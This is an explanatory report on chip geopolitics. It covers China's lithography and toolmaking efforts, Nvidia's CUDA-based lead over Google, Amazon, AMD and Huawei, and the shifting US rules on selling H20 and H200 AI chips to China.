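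China is much further from producing EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype that was still years from production, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). A separate start-up, founded in 2024, showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in October 2026. The company claims that the source produces more than 15 watts and has run continuously for over 100 hours. At 15 watts, exposing a wafer would take about 17 times as long as at 250 watts. Staff at the fair told reporters that commercial production was three to five years off, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* also judged the source to be years from viability. ASML took 13 years to get from its first research machines to chips on sale. China may be faster because it knows which approach works,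 but a light source is only one part of the machine.

Chinese companies do much better at other steps. ChinaTalk judges their etching and deposition tools good enough for advanced chips, though perhaps slower than foreign ones and hard to produce in sufficient numbers. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers make over a quarter of all tool sales in China. If lithography accounts for a fifth of those sales and Chinese companies make almost no lithography sales, they have nearly a third of the rest. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but this is weak evidence because KLA mainly sells inspection equipment.

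### Did the controls create China's toolmakers?

Critics argue that the controls created the competitors they were supposed to hold back. China's government had long wanted its fabs to use local tools, but fab managers had little reason to risk an expensive production line on an unproven machine while they could buy a better one. On this view, the controls led reluctant fabs to buy Chinese tools.

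Allen replies that China chose independence long before the American controls. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. In September 2015, a roadmap for the Made in China 2025 programme set targets for tools, including immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. State money also came well before the October 2022 rules. The toolmaker AMEC received an investment from the national chip fund in 2015, and its competitor Naura got $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Allen also points out that China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them without American controls to provoke it.

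This evidence settles when the policy began, but not whether it met its targets. The roadmap called for local companies to supply half of the tools for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020. Bernstein estimates that in 2021, six years after the roadmap and fifteen after the first plan, Chinese companies still had less than a tenth of all tool sales in China. Their share then rose to about 15% in 2023 and over 25% in 2026. CSIS puts the 2023 share at only 9.6%, so the pace of growth is uncertain, but on either figure most of the growth came after October 2022.

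Research spending, however, grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, according to accounts Allen collected from eight Chinese toolmakers. If the 2022 controls had started the boom, growth should have sped up then. His figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish this data and may have responded most strongly to the controls.

The two patterns are consistent if research takes years to produce a tool that a fab will accept. Spending that began in 2015 could then lead to sales in the 2020s even without the controls. Stockpiling also distorts Chinese toolmakers' market share. If they sell $5 billion of equipment a year while imports fall from $45 billion to $30 billion as stockpiling ends, their share rises from 10% to 14% without any increase in their sales. This effect probably explains part of the increase since 2024.

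The best evidence on what the fabs wanted comes from YMTC. In 2019 the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain, and it formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Allen stresses that no significant American controls applied to YMTC then. But the company feared they soon would, because the United States had cut off American chips to the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018. The case supports the critics at least as much as it supports Allen. He accepts that the controls made the government and companies keener on local tools, but argues that this does not mean the controls sped up success, because the rules of 2022 and 2023 also took away American parts and expertise that Chinese toolmakers had relied on.

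Allen argues that lifting the controls would change nothing, because if China could freely buy American nuclear submarines, it would buy them, copy them and keep building its own. That is a fair description of the Chinese government, but most fabs, unlike a navy, have to make a profit. They compete on yield and price, and before the controls they mostly bought foreign tools even though officials encouraged them to buy Chinese ones.

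China would very likely have built a sizeable tool industry without the controls, though more slowly and with fewer orders from its leading fabs. The controls probably helped it most in etching and deposition, where usable Chinese tools already existed and American companies lost customers. They have had less effect in lithography so far. Chinese fabs could still buy from ASML, and the Chinese-made immersion machine missed the 2015 roadmap's deadline by at least a year and a half. However, the founding of Aishengna in August 2023, just as the Japanese and Dutch restrictions were taking effect, looks like a direct response to them.

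The three largest American toolmakers also adapted by shipping more equipment to China from plants in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. This raised the ratio of their sales in China to US equipment exports to China from about 1.1 in 2016 to 3.1 in 2024. Some early controls covered only exports from American soil, so companies could legally avoid them by manufacturing abroad.

### Insurance against a chokepoint

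*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models this kind of reaction in general terms. In the model, a powerful country supplies inputs that others need and threatens to cut them off unless they comply. Each target weighs complying against losing the supply, so the most the powerful country can demand depends on how much worse the target's alternatives are. Economies of scale increase that power, because the alternatives get worse as the main supplier gains customers.

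Governments in the model anticipate this. Before any threat, they can subsidise a home supplier or tax imports, giving up some of the gains from trade to be less exposed. Each government decides for itself and ignores the effect on others. When one country leaves the main supplier, the supplier loses some of its scale and becomes less useful to everyone else, so together the countries reduce their exposure more than is good for them.

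Under a standard formula for demand, most of the protection against losing a dominant supplier comes from the first few percentage points of market share held by other suppliers. If a supplier with a share s of the market disappears, the effective price is multiplied by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power 1/(σ − 1), where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. If σ is 5 and ASML has 98.7% of the immersion market, as ChinaTechNews reports, losing ASML would multiply the effective price by almost 3. If other suppliers had 10% of the market, the price would be multiplied by 1.8, and if they had half, by 1.2.

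On this reasoning, even 20 mediocre Chinese machines a year would matter, because they would weaken the threat to withhold service or parts. But the formula assumes that buyers can make the remaining supply work for any task if they pay enough. That is roughly true of immersion machines, since a fab can accept slower tools and lower yields. The assumption fails for EUV, where ASML is the only supplier and the formula gives an infinite price.

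The model also fits the controls on China imperfectly, because it concerns threats that a target can avoid by making concessions, and the United States has not offered to sell China EUV machines in return for any concession. Once a ban is unconditional, a government that wants the product has a strong reason to develop its own, and promises of restraint come too late to dissuade it.

The MATCH Act's treatment of the Netherlands and Japan is much closer to the model, since both countries can avoid American penalties by changing their own rules. Their toolmakers could protect themselves by removing American technology from their tools, as European satellite makers tried to do after 1999. One Japanese executive told CSIS that his company would develop separate supply chains for the American and Chinese blocs, and some Chinese customers already ask toolmakers to keep American citizens off their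 orders. ASML would find a full separation very hard because it would have to move or replace the production of its light sources, which took it and Cymer more than a decade to make powerful enough.

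## AI processors: the hold of Nvidia's chips and software

Companies can buy AI processors from several makers, whereas chipmakers can buy EUV machines only from ASML. Even so, most of the AI computing power sold comes from Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing power that the major chip companies shipped between April and June 2026 at 62.5%, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. That share has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025. Large technology companies have spent years trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, and American export controls have forced Chinese developers to try to do so much faster.

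### From graphics to neural networks

A graphics processor works out the colours of millions of pixels by doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Neural networks need much the same ability, because training or running one mostly consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is good at complicated instructions but does only a few things at a time. Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* that the single channel between the CPU and its memory quickly became a bottleneck when researchers tried to train networks with many layers.

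In the early 2000s, a few researchers ran neural networks on graphics processors, but they had to write their calculations as drawing commands. Nvidia removed that obstacle in 2007 by releasing CUDA, which let people write general programs for its graphics processors in a version of the C language. CUDA worked on the cards that Nvidia sold to gamers, so a student could try it cheaply.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto convinced the field with a network they had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards in five to six days. They entered it in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, where its five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another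 team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of neural-network routines tuned for its own chips. Researchers write their models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which call these routines in the background. Most researchers therefore never wrote CUDA code, but their models still ran best on Nvidia's chips. As more people used those chips, framework developers had more reason to test on them first, which made the chips more attractive to new users. This is the feedback in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

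Neural networks would probably have moved to graphics processors even without CUDA, because these processors suited the calculations and other companies made them too. Nvidia's lead over those companies is harder to explain without CUDA.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long neglect of deep neural networks. She dates the first of the necessary methods to 1963, and researchers had most of the others by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept the approach until the 2010s. Companies and laboratories built specialised machines for AI in those years, but most of these suited programs based on logic, and later chips for neural networks had too few customers to pay for new versions. Most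 AI researchers worked on systems of logical rules, which were easy to write in the programming languages they already used.

Graphics processors reversed these fortunes. Convolutional networks, the kind that won in 2012, pass small filters across an image, and programmers can turn that operation into large matrix multiplications. In 2017 Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsule networks to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. A capsule network has small groups of neurons, and it calculates over several rounds which groups in the next layer should receive each group's output. Hooker cites work by Paul Barham and Michael Isard showing that these steps ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, because those chips are optimised for matrix multiplication.

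Capsule networks may have failed for other reasons, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The neglect of neural networks is better evidence, because their later success showed that the idea was good. Their history also shows that an idea can fail for decades and still succeed once the hardware changes.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current AI. It warns that chips tuned for transformers, the design behind most language models, may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing word by word. Text diffusion is a weak example, since the start-up Inception Labs reported that year that its text-diffusion model wrote over 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on ordinary Nvidia chips.

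*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available can help create a market for them. Hooker's own figures suggest a limit to this influence. She put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, and reported that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Chip companies can afford to design for research that already has commercial users, but an untested idea rarely has any.

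### What it costs to leave Nvidia

The most visible obstacle to switching from Nvidia is rewriting code. PyTorch breaks a model into operations and passes each one to a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. Developers of large models often write their own kernels to gain speed, and these depend on details such as how much memory sits next to each processing unit. Hindustan Times notes that AMD offers a tool, HIPIFY, that translates supported CUDA code for its own platform, ROCm, but that AMD says the two platforms' tools "are not directly interchangeable". A translated kernel can also run correctly but slowly.

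In 2023 MosaicML, a company that trained language models for customers, ran its usual training code on AMD's MI250 chips without changing it, and the models trained normally. The MI250 was about 16% faster than Nvidia's A100 according to its specifications, but in practice it ran at 80% of the speed of the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and 73% of the speed of the version with more memory. At 80%, a buyer needs 25% more chips for the same work, so each MI250 has to be at least a fifth cheaper to buy and run to match the A100 on cost. This was an easy case because the code was standard PyTorch and the models were small enough to need few chips.

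Debugging is harder to plan for. When a model gives poor answers on a new chip, the fault may lie in the model, the kernel, the compiler (which turns code into instructions for the chip) or the chip itself. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on several kinds of chip, described such a case in September 2025. A change to its own software had exposed a fault in the compiler for Google's chips, and this fault sometimes made a model choose the wrong next word. It appeared only with certain settings and batch sizes, so engineers had trouble reproducing it.

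Large models also need many chips working together, and each maker connects them differently. Nvidia and AMD both sell racks of 72 GPUs, Amazon's newest servers link up to 144 chips, and Google's Ironwood chips come in groups of 9,216. Engineers who divide a model to suit one arrangement have to divide it again for another, then check that the chips do not spend too much time waiting for one another.

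Most staff who can do this work learned it on Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm's publishing arm, counts mentions of chips in AI research papers. It projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, about 91% of them for Nvidia and about 1% for AMD. AMD's count nearly doubled in a year, but from only 251.

Software that hides the differences between chips removes some of the work of switching. A model written in plain PyTorch can often run on another maker's chip with few changes, and Amazon says PyTorch runs on its chips "without modification". OpenAI released Triton in 2021 as a simpler language for writing kernels, and its compiler can now produce code for both Nvidia and AMD chips. Triton saves much of the rewriting, but somebody still has to tune and debug the compiler for each new chip. Triton also does little for the connections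 between chips.

### The challengers in late 2026

The shares below are Epoch AI's estimates for April to June 2026, as reported by Hindustan Times. They are considerably uncertain, partly because they are based on shipments for some companies and deliveries for others.

| Maker | Share of AI computing power | Main software | Some outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% | CUDA | Most large AI developers and cloud companies |
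| Google (TPU) | 25.4% | JAX and XLA | Anthropic, Meta, Apple, Oracle |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 4.6% | Neuron | Anthropic, OpenAI, Uber |
| AMD | 4.1% | ROCm | OpenAI |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 3.2% | CANN | Chinese companies |

Google designed its tensor processing unit, or TPU, more than a decade ago for its own services and only recently began selling the chips for use outside its cloud. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* reports that sales to outside companies first appeared in Google's accounts in the second quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* cites an estimate of $12 billion for direct sales in 2026 and a forecast of more than $135 billion for 2028. Morgan Stanley expects $108 billion in 2028. Both forecasts assume AI spending keeps growing.

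Google's share was probably higher by autumn. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter. Together they had the computing power of 2 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, double the previous quarter's total. If Google's whole supply had doubled while everyone else's stayed the same, its share would have risen from 25% to about 40%. Nvidia was also growing, so the true figure was lower.

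Amazon's chips are mostly available through its own cloud. In the spring of 2026 Amazon reported revenue commitments of over $225 billion for its Trainium chips and claimed that Trainium2 did about 30% more work per dollar than comparable GPUs. Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* puts Amazon's chip sales at more than $25 billion a year, including ordinary processors, and reports that Amazon plans to make Trainium more widely available in late 2027. AMD is Nvidia's closest competitor in GPUs. Its data-centre business earned $8.5 billion in the three months to September, compared with $89 billion for Nvidia's in the three months to July.

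The size of Nvidia's lead also depends on what is measured. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates for all AI chips sold up to mid-2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of peak computing power but 73% of the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and need a lot of fast memory. Google's newest TPUs had about 14% of the agent capacity. Epoch AI calculated these figures from hardware specifications, without accounting for software quality. One Nvidia system ran at about half the calculated speed when Epoch AI checked it on a real model.

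### Why the largest buyers moved first

Moving to another chip takes a team of specialists, and its size depends little on how many chips the buyer will use. Suppose a company needs 40 engineers at $500,000 a year each, or $20 million in total, to keep its models running well on a second kind of chip. If Trainium2 provides 30% more computing per dollar than GPUs, as Amazon claims, the same work costs 23% less (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77). The team then pays for itself only if the company spends more than about $87 million a year on computing. A university laboratory that spends $1 million would lose money by switching, while an AI developer that spends $10 billion would save about $2.3 billion.

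Contracts fit this pattern. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI has contracted for, measured by the electricity the systems will use. Nvidia is to supply 10 gigawatts, AMD 6, and Broadcom 10 with a chip designed for OpenAI. Only 1 of Anthropic's 6 gigawatts is Nvidia's. Most of this capacity does not exist yet, so the figures reflect the companies' plans more than their current use. In research papers, by contrast, mentions of TPUs fell by 7% in 2026.

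Google had a further advantage because it both owned the chip and was its first large customer. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology can pay to overcome an early disadvantage. Google could do so without persuading any outside programmer to leave CUDA. Epoch AI finds that Google's own TPUs gave it more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon had.

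Large buyers can also gain without switching, because they can credibly threaten to leave Nvidia and small customers can't. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, argues that customers benefit from TPUs "even before turning one on", since the threat gets them a better deal from Nvidia. It had learned in 2025 that one large buyer, Anthropic, wanted at least a million TPUs.

Price and performance do not explain all of these deals. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so its choice of their chips is weaker evidence of quality than an unconnected buyer's would be. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases TPUs, whereas Nvidia has said it would cover at most 25% of a deal. Nvidia also cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so some customers buy from its competitors simply because those companies have chips to sell.

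If the shortage ended, some of those customers might return, but long contracts would hold many of them for years. Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* reports analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's estimate that OpenAI will seek about 12 million TPUs for 2028 and 2029 and Anthropic about 14 million. Kuo expects 30 to 33 million to ship in those two years. Meeting both requests in full would use about four-fifths of the total and leave little for Google itself, so the two companies may not get everything they ask for.

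### China's forced move to Huawei

Chinese developers had less choice, because from October 2022 American rules barred them from buying Nvidia's best chips. Huawei had announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018, so it already had a product and some of the software. CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, contains the kernels and the tools for writing new ones. Huawei has its own framework, MindSpore, and an adapter that lets PyTorch models run on Ascend chips. In 2025 it said it would publish CANN's source code so outside programmers could fix and extend it.

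Running a finished model on a new chip is much easier than training one on it. A company can run many copies of a model on separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep running. Training a large model ties thousands of chips together for weeks, and one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all of them. Numerical errors too small to matter in a single answer can also build up and ruin the training.

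Huawei has shown that large models can be trained on its chips. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The run reached 30% of the chips' rated speed. Meta had reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia chips, though that model's design was easier to run efficiently. Huawei could also assign the engineers who designed the chips and wrote CANN to the project, while outside developers have to wait for their help.

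DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, had less success. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that it had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures, even though Huawei had sent a team of engineers. It still planned to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. By mid-2026 Chinese suppliers had more than half of their home market for AI chips, but *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that training the most advanced models still depended on Nvidia. Chinese developers do not always disclose which chips they used, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much training has moved to Chinese chips.

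Without the export controls, most Chinese developers would probably have kept buying Nvidia's chips, while Huawei went on developing Ascend for its own use and for state customers. The controls gave Huawei the demanding outside users it had lacked. When developers get a model to run on Ascend, they write kernels and fixes that can be reused for the next one, so porting should get easier even if the chips do not improve.

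### Competition inquiries into Nvidia

French officials searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023. According to Assodigitale's *Nvidia verso la chiusura dell’indagine antitrust francese su GPU e software CUDA*, the French competition authority was concerned about the industry's dependence on CUDA, which it described in 2024 as the only software fully compatible with some key GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, reported in July that the inquiry was almost complete. The authority had not published specific charges. It can fine Nvidia up to 10% of worldwide revenue, which would be over $35 billion at the current rate of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

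The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that officials have asked about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether it pressured customers. According to *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026), they have also explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment. Such an offer would be hard to refuse during a shortage, and once a customer had Nvidia's network, adding another maker's chips would cost more. The investigation had not led to a lawsuit by late November 2026 and may never do so.

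Officials are also examining two deals. Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. In December 2025 it made a $20 billion agreement with Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running models quickly. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive, but Groq remained a separate company. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%* reports that the department is reviewing whether Nvidia and Groq chose that structure to limit antitrust scrutiny.

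The clearest result so far came in an earlier merger case, when the US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly every phone. Nvidia gave up the $40 billion deal two months later. An authority can stop a merger before the companies combine their products and staff, but it has much less power over CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which developers have used for almost twenty years. A fine would not change the kernels they have already written for it. Even if an authority ordered Nvidia to let CUDA programs run on other chips, competitors would still have to do the tuning and debugging.

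### A new supplier or a new kind of chip?

China's forced move away from Nvidia was faster than the commercial one. Google needed more than ten years to reach a quarter of the world's new AI computing power, while Chinese suppliers passed half of their home market less than four years after the October 2022 rules. But Chinese developers started buying domestic chips before they could move their hardest work to them, whereas Google trains its best Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Google and Amazon. The commercial buyers could keep using Nvidia's chips until the alternative was ready, and many still use both.

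Neither move has changed the basic kind of chip much. A TPU leaves out the parts of a GPU that draw images and has larger blocks of circuits for multiplying matrices. Trainium and Ascend chips also have such blocks, and Nvidia has added them to its own GPUs since 2017. All of these chips use fast memory beside the processor to run the same kinds of neural network. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, so a buyer who leaves Nvidia for Google still depends on TSMC. Huawei is the main exception, because SMIC now makes its AI chips in China.

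Start-ups have tried more unusual designs. Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, and Groq kept a model's weights in memory on the chip to avoid waiting for data. Air Street Press projects only 264 mentions of Groq's chips and 242 of Cerebras's for 2026. Nvidia now has a licence to Groq's technology. Both designs target the networks that companies already use, so they might not help a method that needs a different kind of calculation.

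Google plans to specialise its chips further. In November 2026 it announced two more versions of its TPUs, one for confidential work and one for models that read very long texts. Its chip chief, Amin Vahdat, told The Straits Times that the future was "going to be about specialisation". More specialised chips should lower costs for companies that run today's models. But if Hooker is right, they will also make methods that don't fit them more expensive to try.

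## AI chip sales to China: banned, allowed again, then refused

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began to license sales of the H200, a chip at least as good as the ones it had first banned, but the Chinese government kept most of them out. By November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, while buyers on the mainland faced prices three times as high as a year earlier. The case therefore tests whether a government can restore another country's dependence on its chips after breaking it.

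### Speed limits and the chips designed to fit them

Before 2022 Washington mostly restricted sales to particular companies, such as Huawei. The October 2022 rules covered the whole of China and set limits for the chips themselves. A chip needed a licence if it reached both a speed limit and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second for its connections to other chips. The rules now measure speed as total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the limit.

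Nvidia made new versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated as fast as the originals but had slower connections to other chips. They exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The slower connections probably made little difference to buyers. If a training job on A100s spends 90% of its time calculating and 10% exchanging data, cutting the connection speed by a third makes the job only 5% longer. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

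In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, dropped connection speed from the test. It also began to count performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from replacing one large forbidden chip with several small ones. Most data-centre chips now needed a licence at a TPP of 2,400 or more, and densely packed ones at 1,600 or more. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368.

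The permitted H20 calculates at less than a sixth of the speed of the banned H100, but its memory is faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. A language model must read all its parameters from memory to generate each word. If they take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 57 times a second and the H100 48 times. A model serving a single user could therefore generate text faster on the H20. A company that serves many users at once can use each read for all of them, which makes calculating speed more important.

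### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia began designing a replacement with ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. In July the administration changed its mind, and in August BIS licensed the H20 and AMD's MI308 on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds.

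American and Chinese officials were negotiating over tariffs at the time. In July the United States also dropped a new licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. The Congressional Research Service notes that some former officials objected to exchanging security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, because earlier administrations had refused to negotiate on such terms.

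Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again. The country's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip in July. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that official guidance in August led to widespread cancellations of H20 contracts. By September, the regulator had in effect blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China. These actions were an early sign that Beijing might limit imports even when Washington allowed them. But the H20 was a weak chip for training, so officials gave up less by discouraging it than they would by refusing a better one.

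### The H200 rule

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the money going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that carried this out, took effect on January 15. Officials had until then refused licences for these sales by default, and now they would consider each case.

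The policy applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and memory that runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X comes just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so officials probably set the limits to fit that chip. Chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, were well above the limits. The B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000.

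According to Financial Express, exporters also had to meet several conditions. They could ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as they shipped to American customers for domestic use. They had to show that the sales would not reduce the supply available to Americans and that the buyer screened its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

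The testing condition meant that a chip from TSMC's plant in Taiwan had to travel to China through the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that officials would still refuse, by default, sales shipped to China from anywhere else. The detour also let the government collect its money through a 25% tariff on chips entering the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and another law stops BIS from charging for licences, which may be why the administration chose an import tariff.

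| Date | Main limit | Chips Nvidia could offer China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 together with connections of 600 GB/s | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP of 2,400 for most data-centre chips, 1,600 for dense ones | H20, L20, L2 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 as well | Weaker chips with ordinary graphics memory |
| August 2025 | H20 licensed, with 15% of proceeds to the government | H20 |
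| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and memory of 6,500 GB/s | H200 |

### Licences, deliveries and the chips in Hong Kong

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on November 19, 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The exact number approved was 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

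Most of the large approvals were for 75,000 chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) found that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia, and that subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which together account for about 31% of the approved chips, are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales.

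The records date from May 11, 2026, and mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that no H200s had arrived by May. It also reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. In December 2025 officials had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted, and had considered requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says that in July 2026 officials told several companies they could import a limited number of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference (running finished models). Over the following months several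 large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, for the three months to October 25, 2026. In the previous quarter, China accounted for less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. If all this revenue came from 600,000 chips, each sold for at most $5,500, yet a much weaker Nvidia card for the Chinese market sells for about $11,400. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the sales yet, or fewer chips may be in storage than the two people said.

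On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was temporary. China's import limits or growing pressure in Congress could explain it. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States did not need further restrictions on older Nvidia chips, according to Báo Quảng Ninh, a Vietnamese newspaper.

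### Who supplies the Chinese market

The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Baptista and Pan, who saw its report for Reuters, give these figures:

| Supplier or type | Shipments | Share | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | Down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | Up from over 300,000 |
| Alibaba's T-Head | not given | 7% | not given |
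| Cambricon | not given | 5% | not given |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | not given | 4% | not given |
| Hygon | not given | 3% | not given |
| All GPUs | 991,000 | 49% | Down 26% |
| All other accelerators | 1,016,000 | 51% | Up nearly 80% |

The percentage changes imply a total of about 1.9 million a year earlier, with Nvidia's share at about 64%. The market therefore grew by only about 5%, and Chinese chips gained mostly by replacing Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend chips are among the non-GPU accelerators, which now outnumber GPUs.

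Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. IDC's figure of 34% seems to contradict him, but IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Since no licensed H200s had arrived by May, most of the 678,000 chips were probably weaker models.

This is why the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910C can do about 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs and all of Nvidia's were H20s, Huawei supplied more than four times as much computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia's were all H200s instead, Nvidia supplied one and a half times as much as Huawei. Both cases are consistent with IDC's count, although the second is very unlikely.

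Even TPP is only a rough guide to what buyers can do with the chips. The H20 has faster memory than the 910C, so the gap between them in running models is smaller than the gap in TPP. IDC said that competition was shifting from individual chips to how well many chips work together.

### How much computing power can China make?

Epoch AI provides the best available figure, attributing 3.2% of the world's new AI computing power to Huawei. According to IDC, the five Chinese companies in the table had 47% of Chinese shipments, including Huawei's 28%. If the other four companies' chips were on average as powerful as Huawei's, all five supplied roughly 5% of that computing power. The true figure is probably lower because Huawei makes some of the strongest Chinese chips.

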